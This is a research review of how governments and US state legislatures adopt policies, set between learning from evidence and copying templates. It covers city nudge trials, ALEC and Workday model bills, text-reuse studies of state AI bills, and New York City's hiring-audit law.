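Governments often don't act on evidence even from their own tests, which should be the easiest to learn from. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, went back to 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials between 2015 and 2019. The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services, had helped to design the trials. In each one, a city department tested a letter, email or similar message meant to prompt people to act, for example by paying an overdue traffic fine. Most trials tested a new message, and the rest reworded one that the department already sent. The cities kept using a tested version after only 27% of the trials, even though the messages cost little, city staff had helped to write them, and any political obstacles had been overcome before the trial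 began.

Success made surprisingly little difference. In a policy brief of the same title, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) give the counts, along with what experts had predicted:

| Result of the trial | Cities that adopted a tested version | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 4 of 16 (25%) | 11% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 6 of 24 (25%) | 23% |
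| Positive and statistically significant | 10 of 33 (30%) | 47% |

There were too few trials to show that evidence didn't matter. By a rough calculation, the true adoption rate after clear successes could be from 15 percentage points below to 26 points above the rate after the other trials. Adoption also rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, though this difference could also be due to chance. Still, evidence is unlikely to have mattered as much as the experts expected.

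Adoption depended far more on whether the city was already sending the communication before the trial. Cities adopted a tested version in 14 of 21 trials that modified an existing communication, but in only 6 of 52 that created a new one. After a trial with a new communication, the cities that didn't adopt it sent nothing. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. They conclude that the main cause was organizational inertia. City employees gave a similar account. They rated priority from decision-makers above money, staff and training as a help in adopting successful versions, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful.

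If cities had adopted every effective version, the outcomes they were trying to improve would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the actual gain was about 0.9 points.

A city that drops a successful letter has failed to learn, but that isn't evidence that it copied anyone. The study shows that a good result may do little by itself, even when a government paid attention to the question and has its own results. Officials seem more likely to use evidence when they can fit it into something they already do. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in municipalities that were already sending a communication, though they caution that another model could explain the difference.

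A high adoption rate does not prove that a government learns from policy experiments. DellaVigna and colleagues cite research on China in which 54% of 633 regional policy experiments became national policy. A government could reach that rate by choosing the experiments that succeeded or by expanding those its leaders already favoured. To tell which, researchers have to compare how often successful and failed experiments were adopted, as DellaVigna and colleagues did for the 73 trials.

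### Whose experience counts

Ideology affects which evidence officials are willing to look at. In national surveys for *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) gave American municipal officials short descriptions of other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology ran against a policy were relatively unwilling to learn more about it. They became more willing if the description stressed that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Officials who would normally favour the policy also showed a partisan bias.

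An official who wants to know more about a policy after hearing that it worked is open to learning, even if she dislikes the policy. Her reaction to hearing that her own party supports a policy is harder to interpret. She may reasonably infer that the policy suits people who share her aims, or she may just be following her party. The experiments measured only officials' interest in more information, so they probably understate how much ideology affects how officials vote.

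Hjort and colleagues found little of this bias among the Brazilian officials, who on average showed no tendency to read studies in ways that confirmed their earlier beliefs or to treat good news about a programme differently from bad news. Ideological resistance to evidence seems to depend a good deal on the subject, and early childhood programmes may divide Brazilian mayors less than housing policy divides American officials.

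Party also now better predicts which states adopt the same laws. In a 2022 version of their study, with 733 policies, DellaVigna and Kim found that from the 1950s to the 1990s a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states already had it. Since 2000, adoption by states that vote the same way has been by far the strongest predictor. Proximity still predicts adoption about as well as before.

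State decisions about joining Medicaid have become more partisan. When the programme started in 1966, 26 states joined within a year and 37 within two, and their voting patterns did not predict which went first. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, later offered states money to cover more adults. The terms were similar but more generous, with the federal government paying the full cost until 2016 and 90% afterwards. States with more Republican voters expanded later or not at all, although a larger share of their residents would have benefited.

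These patterns are evidence against the idea that states choose policies mainly by their results, but not evidence of copying. According to *How do public officials learn about policy?*, officials of the same party answer to voters with similar interests, so they may try the same solutions independently.

DellaVigna and Kim tested possible explanations for why politically similar states pass the same laws. These states had not become more alike in crime, mortality or poverty, so increasingly similar problems are probably not the reason. Adding migration between states to the model did not change the effect of politics. In the last two decades, states where one party gained control of the governorship and both legislative chambers became more likely to pass laws associated with that party, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones. DellaVigna and Kim found no such effect in earlier decades.

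They conclude that state politicians have become more polarized. A party that wins control of a state may not need another state's example to enact its programme, although several states could still get the same programme from a national party or an allied group. The growing influence of party therefore weakens the case for learning but adds little support for emulation.

### Learning too quickly

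Some governments look at a policy's results elsewhere but evaluate them poorly. Weyland (2007), in *Bounded Rationality and Policy Diffusion*, studied how Latin American governments responded to Chile's 1981 pension reform, which replaced a public system with private individual accounts. Several countries in the region adopted versions of it in the 1990s.

Weyland explains the officials' choices by mental shortcuts that psychologists had found in individuals. Officials paid most attention to Chile because its reform was bold and nearby, and less to equally relevant experience further away, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They also took a short run of good results as proof that the system would keep working, an error psychologists attribute to the representativeness heuristic. When they adapted Chile's design to their own countries, they stayed close to the original, which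 psychologists call anchoring.

This is learning by definition, since the officials cared about results. But it produces much the same pattern as emulation, a quick regional wave of similar laws that all follow one prominent example. Weyland relied on interviews and documents to find out how officials had reasoned.

The reforms fit the hurried learning that Simmons and colleagues consider close to emulation. If a ministry sincerely studies another country's reform but looks only at that one case over a few good years, its decision may be hardly better than a copied one.

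### Bills from outside the legislature

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where state legislators and business representatives meet to discuss and exchange policies, is the best-known supplier of model bills in the United States. Researchers have studied its bills because they show plainly what business wants from government.

In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted bills from the proposals. The ratio of enacted to introduced bills is about 15%.

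In 2019, journalists at USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity searched bills for text from a wider range of groups, including industry associations and liberal organizations. They found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

The two totals are similar but count different things. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin covered a single organization over 19 years and included bills that shared an ALEC proposal's concepts without its exact language. The journalists counted nearly complete copies from many sources over a much shorter period. Neither total measures how much of all lawmaking comes from templates. The 1,573 laws derived from ALEC average fewer than two per state per year, and most legislatures pass hundreds of laws annually. But one statute on voting or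 policing may matter more than dozens of routine ones.

Brookings' *ALEC's influence over lawmaking in state legislatures* tracked ALEC's model bills through the 2011–2012 session and found that legislators introduced some of them word for word. The bills were more likely than most legislation to become law, and those that passed usually concerned controversial social and economic issues. This doesn't establish that ALEC's text helped the bills pass, because its allies may have introduced them mainly where they already had the votes.

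Linder and colleagues also compared the text of state bills from 2008 to 2015 and found that Republicans' bills resembled Republican bills in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled Democratic ones. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which distributes conservative model bills, may be part of the reason. Republicans' shared aims could also contribute, and the similarity scores don't show how much each matters.

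The evidence on who relies on templates is more useful than the totals. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) argues that lawmakers turn to business when they lack the time and resources to write legislation themselves, especially if they already sympathize with business. He used leaked documents to list the states that enacted ALEC bills in 1995 and the legislators who wrote and sponsored them, as he explained in an article for LSE (2014). States with more conservative legislators enacted more of the bills, as he expected, and so did states that spent less on their legislatures.

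*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) found a similar pattern in the text that states took from one another. Less professional legislatures, which have smaller staffs, lower pay and shorter sessions, copied more of it. Hansen and Jansa later extended this work to consider the complexity of policies as well as the resources of legislatures. These studies and Shipan and Volden's findings on small cities concern different kinds of borrowing, but they all suggest that governments with fewer people to do the work rely more on what others have already done.

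A legislature without staff may still learn. Its members may have good evidence that a policy works and still take the wording from ALEC or another state because they cannot draft a bill themselves. They may also accept a lobbyist's summary of the evidence because they have no one to check it. Counts of copied text include both these cases and bills that a sponsor introduced without reading.

Lobbyists also have influence without supplying any text. The tobacco industry had lobbied for state laws against local smoking rules, and those laws had the largest effect in Shipan and Volden's results. But cities were somewhat more likely to restrict smoking in states with many tobacco lobbyists, perhaps because campaigners who expected to lose in the state capital turned to city councils instead.

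North Carolina's preemption law gave local governments three months to pass smoking rules that would survive it. They had passed 16 before then, and they passed 89 more in those three months. The effects of smoking rules cannot have changed enough in that time to explain the increase. The deadline drove the adoptions, although some councils may well have studied the rules beforehand and been waiting for a reason to act.

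### Does copying outweigh learning?

Volden measured whether states followed successful programmes, Hjort and colleagues whether mayors acted on research, and Hertel-Fernandez where bills came from. Because the studies measured different things, comparing a 10-point rise in the use of tax letters with 1,573 enacted bills can't show whether learning or copying is the stronger mechanism.

Shipan and Volden come closest to measuring learning and imitation on a common scale. In their combined model, a rise of one standard deviation (about 16 percentage points) in the share of the state's population under a rule increases a city's odds of adopting one by about 68%. A larger neighbour's rule increases them by 58%. Learning and imitation are therefore about equally strong in the short run, and learning lasts longer. But this assumes that the first measure captures learning, as Shipan and Volden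 label it. If it mostly reflects a wish to keep up with the rest of the state, emulation is far stronger than learning. A ban by the state has a larger effect than either measure.

The choice of cases also biases the evidence. Researchers who look for learning find some, but they tend to pick policies with measurable results, such as health insurance, which are easier to learn from. Research on ALEC finds that the organization's legislation spreads, which is to be expected because ALEC exists to spread it. A fair test would take a random sample of laws and record what results were available for each one, who knew about them and where the text came from, which none of these studies did.

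Research has not shown that emulation, templates and lobbying usually outweigh learning. The experiment in Brazil and Volden's study of health insurance are evidence against the stronger view that governments hardly learn at all. The research does support a narrower claim, that governments often adopt policies, and even more often wording, without much attention to results, and that good results alone frequently fail to change what they do. Results count for more when someone brings them to officials who are not already opposed and who can act on them cheaply.

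A shortage of staff is the best-supported predictor of copying. Studies of small cities, of business templates and of text that states borrow from one another have all linked the two. These findings are correlations, however, and places with small governments differ from others in many ways. None of the studies randomly assigned extra staff to legislatures to see whether they copied less.

Haste probably also encourages copying, because studying a policy takes longer than copying it. Hertel-Fernandez cites lack of time as well as lack of resources to explain who uses business bills. There is less direct evidence about time than about staff. Cities that imitated others did so quickly, but this doesn't show that haste led them to imitate.

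Complexity should encourage lawmakers to borrow text in particular, because a technical statute takes more work to draft and a small office is less able to judge the alternatives. It may also make learning harder, because an outsider cannot easily tell which part of a complicated law produced the result. The clearest evidence of learning comes from much simpler policies, such as tax reminder letters, an idea a city can copy quickly and find out within months whether people are paying.

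Public attention seems to help learning in some ways and hinder it in others. It can persuade leaders to make a subject a priority, which the city employees in DellaVigna and colleagues' survey thought they needed most. But it can also make a practical question partisan. DellaVigna and Kim found that 77 state laws and rules on COVID-19 spread largely among politically similar states, whereas vaccination policies since 1975 had not. Legislators may therefore have more reason to look for evidence on a prominent issue, but be less willing to take it from states run by the other party.

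## How much text do state AI bills share, and who supplied it?

Kim's 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, compared the wording of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and found little copying between states. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), released by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University in January 2026, searched 1,804 state and federal bills for passages from three model bills and found few bills that closely matched a model. Research on earlier laws would lead one to expect a lot of borrowed text, because AI is a technical subject that became urgent quickly and most legislatures have few people who can draft bills on it.

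### Repetition within states

Much of the similarity Kim found was between bills from the same state. Legislators brought back bills from earlier sessions and filed near-duplicates within a single session, which Kim calls symbolic duplication. Bills from different states sometimes described AI in similar terms but seldom reused text from another state's earlier sessions. Kim takes this as a sign of cautious or selective diffusion. According to *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a 2026 conference paper that also covers more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions.

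Repetition within states can badly distort a simple count of matches. Suppose two legislators introduce identical bills, one in each chamber of the same state, and reintroduce them in the next two sessions. The six bills form 15 matching pairs, even though no other state has used the text.

It makes sense that bills share definitions more than other text. A legislator who wants to regulate hiring software first has to define it, and copying another state's definition saves work. Two states may also take a definition from a common source, such as a federal statute. Still, a copied definition can matter more than pages of copied procedure, because it determines which companies have to follow the procedure.

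Kim's results are evidence against large-scale copying of AI bills between states. Kim concludes that similar wording often reflects legislative routine and signalling rather than direct diffusion. But rare copying isn't evidence of learning. A legislator can follow a prestigious state without copying its wording, and one who reintroduces last year's bill unchanged probably hasn't been studying results elsewhere.

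### Three model bills

Pham and colleagues collected bills that legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 of them in the states and 240 in Congress. They compared these with templates from a company, a civil-rights group and a conservative network:

- Workday, which sells personnel software, circulated a draft bill on automated decision tools.
- The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law wrote the Online Civil Rights Act.
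- ALEC wrote the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act.

They split every text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. They then used fuzzy matching to score how closely each template sentence resembled a passage in a bill. If at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80% or more, they called the bill highly similar to the template.

Sentences that score 80% can still differ in important ways. Replacing "controlling" with "substantial" in a 150-character sentence would still give a score of about 95%. But a law on software that is a substantial factor in hiring covers far more software than one limited to software that is the controlling factor.

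| Template | Made public or finalized | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | March 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

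The 25 matches amount to about 1.4% of the bills. That figure is a little misleading, since about 30% of the sample concerned task forces and many other bills dealt with deepfakes or schools, where nobody would use a draft on hiring software. Pham and colleagues put 319 bills in a category for consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. Even if all 21 matches with the Workday and Lawyers' Committee texts are in that category, they make up less than 7% of it.

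The Lawyers' Committee's civil-rights template matched 12 bills and Workday's matched nine, but five of the 12 were in Congress, so Workday's matched slightly more state bills. The Lawyers' Committee template is also longer, so the ten-sentence threshold is a smaller share of it, and a bill could pass while leaving most of the template out.

The congressional AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 is the closest copy described in *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026). It follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but omits its title on data security. According to the paper, the template explicitly served as the bill's foundation, and the Lawyers' Committee endorsed the bill.

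The ACLU supplied a model bill too, so it is not a neutral judge of such bills. One of its lawyers had also criticized Workday's draft in the press. But Pham and colleagues applied the same threshold to all three templates and found Workday's text in fewer states than some of the company's other critics have.

The dates make it hard to say who copied whom. Seven of the matching bills are from 2023, before Workday's draft was public and, in nearly every case, before the Lawyers' Committee released its own draft that December. Pham and colleagues say they can't explain the early Workday matches. The company may have shown its draft to legislators privately, or the bills may have influenced the draft. The researchers also used only the latest version of each bill, so a 2023 bill could have gained the matching text through a later amendment. The same explanations could apply to the Lawyers' Committee's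 draft, or that draft and the bills could share a source. The two 2024 bills that match ALEC's model probably also predate its final text, because most state legislatures finish their regular sessions before August.

Earlier studies found that legislatures with small staffs copied more, but these matches don't show that pattern. New York, Massachusetts and California have some of the most professional legislatures in the country, and about 1.7% of their AI bills matched one of the templates, compared with 1.3% across all the states. But each of the three had only two or three matches, so one more or one fewer would change the comparison.

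The partisan pattern is clearer. All four bills that resembled ALEC's template came from states with Republican legislatures, while the state bills that resembled the Lawyers' Committee's came from states with Democratic ones. Workday's matches were also in Democratic states, apart from Oklahoma, perhaps because a company that wants to influence regulation has to go where legislators are planning to regulate.

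### How Workday's draft reached the states

The Record's 2024 investigation, *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, gives the fullest account of how one of these templates spread. Reporter Suzanne Smalley compared a confidential copy of the draft with new bills and found closely matching language in six states. Legislators introduced those bills within six weeks of one another: New York and Washington on January 8, Connecticut and Rhode Island on February 7, Illinois on February 8, and California on February 15.

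In October 2023 Chandler Morse, a vice president at Workday, urged Maryland lawmakers to agree on a common model with other states, and said he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. Maryland lawmakers had not introduced a bill when The Record published its article.

The draft seems to have reached the six states in different ways. In California, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced her bill in a press release that quoted Morse saying Workday was "pleased to have contributed to its development." A Microsoft executive also praised the bill. In Connecticut, Workday executives sent the draft to Senator James Maroney, who told the reporter that he had considered its ideas. In Washington, Representative Clyde Shavers had worked with Workday and other technology companies and spoken to a California legislator whose bill Workday supported.

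Maroney led a working group of legislators from many states and was using it to try to harmonize their AI bills. A Workday executive presented the company's proposals to the group on March 1. The six bills were all public by then, so the presentation can't explain them, but members may have exchanged text earlier.

Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island. If that is true, its language reached those states through somebody else, perhaps a legislator who copied another state's bill. Illinois and Rhode Island account for four of the nine matches that Pham and colleagues later found, so the company's own lobbying may explain only the other five.

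Critics objected most to how the bills defined the tools they covered. In at least six states, the definition included only tools that a developer had built, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision about someone. An employer could avoid the law by saying that its software only advised a human manager. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law." The draft required companies to assess the impact of their own tools, but no independent auditor would check the assessments, and workers couldn't sue under it.

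Workday replied that the law should distinguish between software that controls a decision and software that informs a person who remains accountable for it. It called impact assessments a "tried and tested" tool and noted that the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance under the California bill. The distinction is reasonable, but Workday's answer doesn't quite meet the objection, because an agency that relies on an employer's own account of how it uses a tool will have trouble finding out when that account is wrong.

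Workday had a direct interest in the answer because Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, was suing it. He said its software had led to his rejection for more than 100 jobs. Workday said the suit had no merit.

The legislators and lobbyists in The Record's account talked mainly about keeping state laws consistent. Shavers wanted to spare companies conflicting rules. A Workday lobbyist told Washington lawmakers that the company thought about AI more often than most of them did. Apart from the remark about impact assessments, nobody in the article offered evidence that such a law had worked anywhere. The episode therefore looks like a company supplying text to legislators who wanted expert help and matching rules. The Record's reporting didn't cover every meeting, so somebody may have discussed results in private.

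*Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), published by the Communications Workers of America, a union, lists "Workday bills" in at least 11 states, while Pham and colleagues found close matches in six. The union opposes Workday's bills and regards them as a way for the industry to ask for regulation that would do little to restrain it. It took its list from a presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, and it doesn't give the bill numbers or explain how bills qualified for the list. The list may include bills that borrowed one or two provisions.

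Connecticut shows why a fair count could be higher. Maroney had received Workday's draft, and The Record found that key language in his bill matched it almost word for word. Yet the bill fell below Pham and colleagues' threshold. It may have contained fewer than ten of the template's sentences, or amendments may have removed some. Pham and colleagues also shortened every bill of more than 5,000 words to the passages around AI-related terms, which left 23% of the text on average. If they shortened the Connecticut bill, they could have cut matching sentences. Counting sentences also doesn't measure their importance, and one borrowed sentence about the controlling factor might matter more to an employer than ten others.

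### The drop in 2025

Pham and colleagues found five bills similar to Workday's draft in 2024 but only one in early 2025. They suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocacy groups may have been part of the reason. This is plausible, since a sponsor probably wouldn't want reporters to find a company's confidential draft in her bill, but nobody has interviewed sponsors to find out. The 2025 data end in mid-April, and the numbers are very small. If each of the six bills had been equally likely to appear in either year, there would have been about an 11% chance of one or none in 2025.

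By then, legislators had a new text to work from, and it came from a legislature rather than a company. Colorado had enacted its AI Act in May 2024. In January of that year, legislators who wanted to regulate automated decisions had no state law of this scope to adapt. In 2025, at least 20 other states proposed comprehensive bills modelled on Colorado's act, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Many of these bills stalled when the technology industry opposed them, and Virginia's governor vetoed one that had passed.

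MLex's count of 20 states suggests that another state's law may have been the source for more of the recent bills than any of the three model bills, which makes the 25 template matches look less important. But a journalist can call a bill "modelled on" Colorado's for sharing its structure and aims, even if the two share few sentences. This would fit the finding in *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* that text copied between states is mostly definitions.

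Laws can also shape templates, which then shape later laws. CWA lists Colorado's act among its examples of good legislation, and says that Consumer Reports was developing a model bill to improve on the act and planned to introduce it in "friendly states". A bill based on that model might contain Colorado's words even if no one in the legislature had looked at Colorado.

### Sources the counts miss

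Advocates and companies have written many other templates. CWA mentions a menu of model legislation on workplace surveillance from a committee affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and another in preparation at a labour research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Arizona and Vermont legislators have introduced chatbot bills from a common model. Watwe reports in *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* that the groups behind that model were also talking to lawmakers in eight other states. A search for three templates would not reveal whether advocacy groups have supplied as much text as companies.

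State bills can also draw on city laws. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias, and *Employment & AI*, a page by the lobbying and policy-tracking firm MultiState, describes this law as a template for many state bills. A 2024 bill in New York's legislature, for example, would have required larger employers to assess the impact of such tools and notify job candidates. CWA called the bill a good start but said a committee had gutted it.

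The biggest gap is in deepfakes and other synthetic content. Pham and colleagues counted 542 bills on these subjects, with at least one in every state. Such bills are often short and deal with narrow problems, like fake videos of candidates or sexual images made without consent, so they would be easy to copy. The three templates are of little use for finding out whether legislators did copy them. Pham and colleagues leave open whether legislators copy from one another more in deepfake bills than in other bills.

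The measure also misses paraphrase, though software that compares meanings can catch some of it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) studies the advice that states give schools. It counts identical phrases of five, eight and ten words, and also uses a language model to find sentences with nearly the same meaning. For example, some passages appear in the guidance of both West Virginia and Utah and in a template by TeachAI, an initiative on AI in education. The counts don't show who copied whom. Guidance isn't law, and a state education department can adopt a template without a vote, so copying may be more common in guidance than in bills.

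Comparing bills by meaning could also help where legislators adopt a policy and rewrite it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI policy documents on 31 attributes by comparing their meaning with a written description of each. It is meant to compare the aims of policies rather than to trace text. Two bills with the same profile might have a common source, or their sponsors might just want the same things.

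Both text studies also end before the laws of 2026. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1 of that year, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026). Companion chatbots drew the most activity, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. Eight of those laws passed in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Most of the 14 build on laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. They require warnings that a chatbot isn't human, and address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* describes 12 of the new laws as sharing one basic structure, with some duties that protect all users and extra ones for minors.

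This is the strongest sign so far that AI laws spread between states, and it crosses party lines. No one has yet compared the wording of these laws as Kim or Pham and colleagues did for earlier bills. The states may have followed California and New York, but they were also responding to the same worry about children. Brennen thinks a December 2025 order from President Trump may also have influenced which laws states passed. Trump told federal officials to challenge state AI laws that they considered burdensome, but to leave certain subjects alone, including child safety. Brennen notes that child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway. Legislators did adapt what they took, since Republican bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight.

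### Which states introduce and pass AI bills

Counts of bills and laws can show whether states act after their neighbours do, even when the texts differ. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues tested this on 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. They used an event-history model, which researchers have long used to study the adoption of state lotteries. The model included each state's economy, politics and legislature, as well as whether a bordering state or an ideologically similar one had adopted an AI law.

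Neither kind of neighbour made a statistically significant difference. In the model of first adoptions, a state's odds of adopting were about 2.4 times as high if a bordering state already had an AI law, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the odds to 15 times the odds. When Parinandi and colleagues let states adopt more than once, the estimated effect became slightly negative. For bill proposals, the estimated effect was close to zero, with an interval from 0.4 to about three times the odds.

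These results can't rule out either a large effect or none. They rest on no more than 27 adoptions and 15 explanatory variables, and Mallinson and Jansa found that estimates of neighbours' influence on earlier policies were unstable with fewer than about 20 adoptions. Parinandi and colleagues also counted any AI law as an adoption, so if one state set up a study committee and the next regulated hiring software, their model would count the second state as following the first.

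Party had a weak effect on adoption. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to enact AI laws, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, and it did not hold for proposals. But in about 1,700 votes by legislators on 32 final-passage roll calls, Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protected consumers. Votes on economic development bills showed no clear partisan pattern.

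More professional legislatures were not clearly more or less likely to propose or adopt AI laws. High unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer AI laws, which Parinandi and colleagues attribute to politicians' fear of seeming indifferent to jobs. The inflation result is fragile because they used the national rate, which has only one value per year.

Later studies cover the rush of bills after ChatGPT's release but don't test whether neighbouring states influence each other. In the Brookings analysis *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 bills from January 2023 to October 2025, looking for combinations of conditions shared by states with many AI bills. One group of active states leaned Democratic and had younger populations, and another had high incomes and Democratic governors. New York, California and Illinois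 belong to both. States with Republican-leaning electorates introduced few bills, as did states with older populations and either low incomes or Republican governors.

Denford and colleagues conclude that states need both the will and the means to regulate, but they measure means by income rather than legislative staff. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, used a standard index of legislative professionalism to compare 43 states in 2023 and 2024. Professional legislatures under Democratic control, such as those of California, New York and Massachusetts, had many AI bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one each. There were exceptions, such as Virginia, which ranked 33rd in professionalism but fifth in AI bills. Most of the least professional legislatures were also Republican, so we can't separate the effect of staff from that of party by counting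 bills.

Many state AI bills would not regulate AI. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 on AI. They used a language model, with human checks, to classify what each bill would do. About 62% would regulate AI, and one in four would only set up a task force, study or report. A state that follows another by creating a study committee has taken very little from it, and it might use the committee to learn before acting.

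The total also depends on what counts as an AI bill. Pham and colleagues found four times as many state bills as Brookings did, over a shorter period. The rate of copying is a share of that total, so a broad definition makes copying look rarer.

*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that bills setting up institutions passed most often. By October 2025, 44 of the 114 bills on responsible governance had passed (39%), compared with 15.5% of those on transparency. Bills to protect individuals passed least often. This matters for the template counts because the Workday and Lawyers' Committee texts concern that kind of protection.

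Capacity seems to help states introduce bills more than it helps them pass them. Denford and colleagues found more failed bills in richer and better-educated states, which they attribute to more ambitious proposals and more groups fighting over them. In Kim's models, bills were also less likely to pass in states with larger economies and higher levels of education, but more likely to pass where the legislature had greater institutional capacity. Passage was also more likely if a bill had many co-sponsors or a sponsor politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor.

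By July 2026, Republican and Democratic states were about equally likely to have enacted some kind of AI law. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had done so. They now differ more in what their laws cover, and only Democratic states have passed general laws on frontier models.

Denford and colleagues also found that bills failed less often in states with strong business environments. They attribute this to companies there contributing expertise and helping to write the policy, which reduces opposition. That explanation fits the case of California, where Workday publicly took credit for helping with a bill. But Denford and colleagues had no data on who wrote the bills, so they couldn't tell whether companies had improved them, weakened them or only supported the ones they liked.

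## What results of AI laws were there to learn from?

Shared wording can't show whether legislators knew how another government's law had worked. Often nobody knew, because the law was only months old or hadn't taken effect. For each law, the table gives the date it passed, the similar laws then in force, and the evidence about their effects.

| Law | Passed | Similar law already in force | Evidence about its effects at the time |
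|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | March to May 2024 | New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, since July 2023 | A first compliance study, probably public from January 2024; negotiators had agreed the EU text in December 2023 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Local Law 144 | The same study, which found few published audits |
| Utah HB 452, on mental-health chatbots | March 2025 | None on such chatbots; Utah's own AI disclosure rule, since May 2024 | Lawmakers' experience with the disclosure rule, plus a survey and focus groups |
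| New York RAISE Act | June 2025; amended by March 2026 | None in June; California's SB 53 from January 2026 | None in June; by March, companies' safety frameworks and one alleged violation |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | EU duties on general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Almost none after six weeks |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | May 2026 | Local Law 144, for almost three years | The compliance study and a critical state audit |
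| Illinois SB 315 | May 2026; signed 6 July | SB 53, for five months | Safety frameworks and the alleged violation; the incidents that tested SB 53's reporting rule became public later in July |

Colorado's legislators had the most results to learn from both times they legislated, and nearly all of those results came from one city. Their own 2024 law never took effect, so it provided no evidence of how such a law works in practice.

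### New York City's hiring law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Under older American guidance on job discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't forbid a low one.

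In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So an employer that publishes nothing may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

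The compliance rate therefore depends on a number that nobody outside the companies knows. If $u$ is the share of the 391 employers that used a covered tool, and only those employers published audits, the rate is

$$\frac{18}{391\,u}$$

If 5% of the employers used such tools, about 92% of those users complied, but if half did, about 9% complied. A legislator could not have told from the study whether employers were obeying the law, though it would have been useful to learn that compliance was unclear.

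Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), he called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance that the city's consumer and worker protection department had missed, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate.

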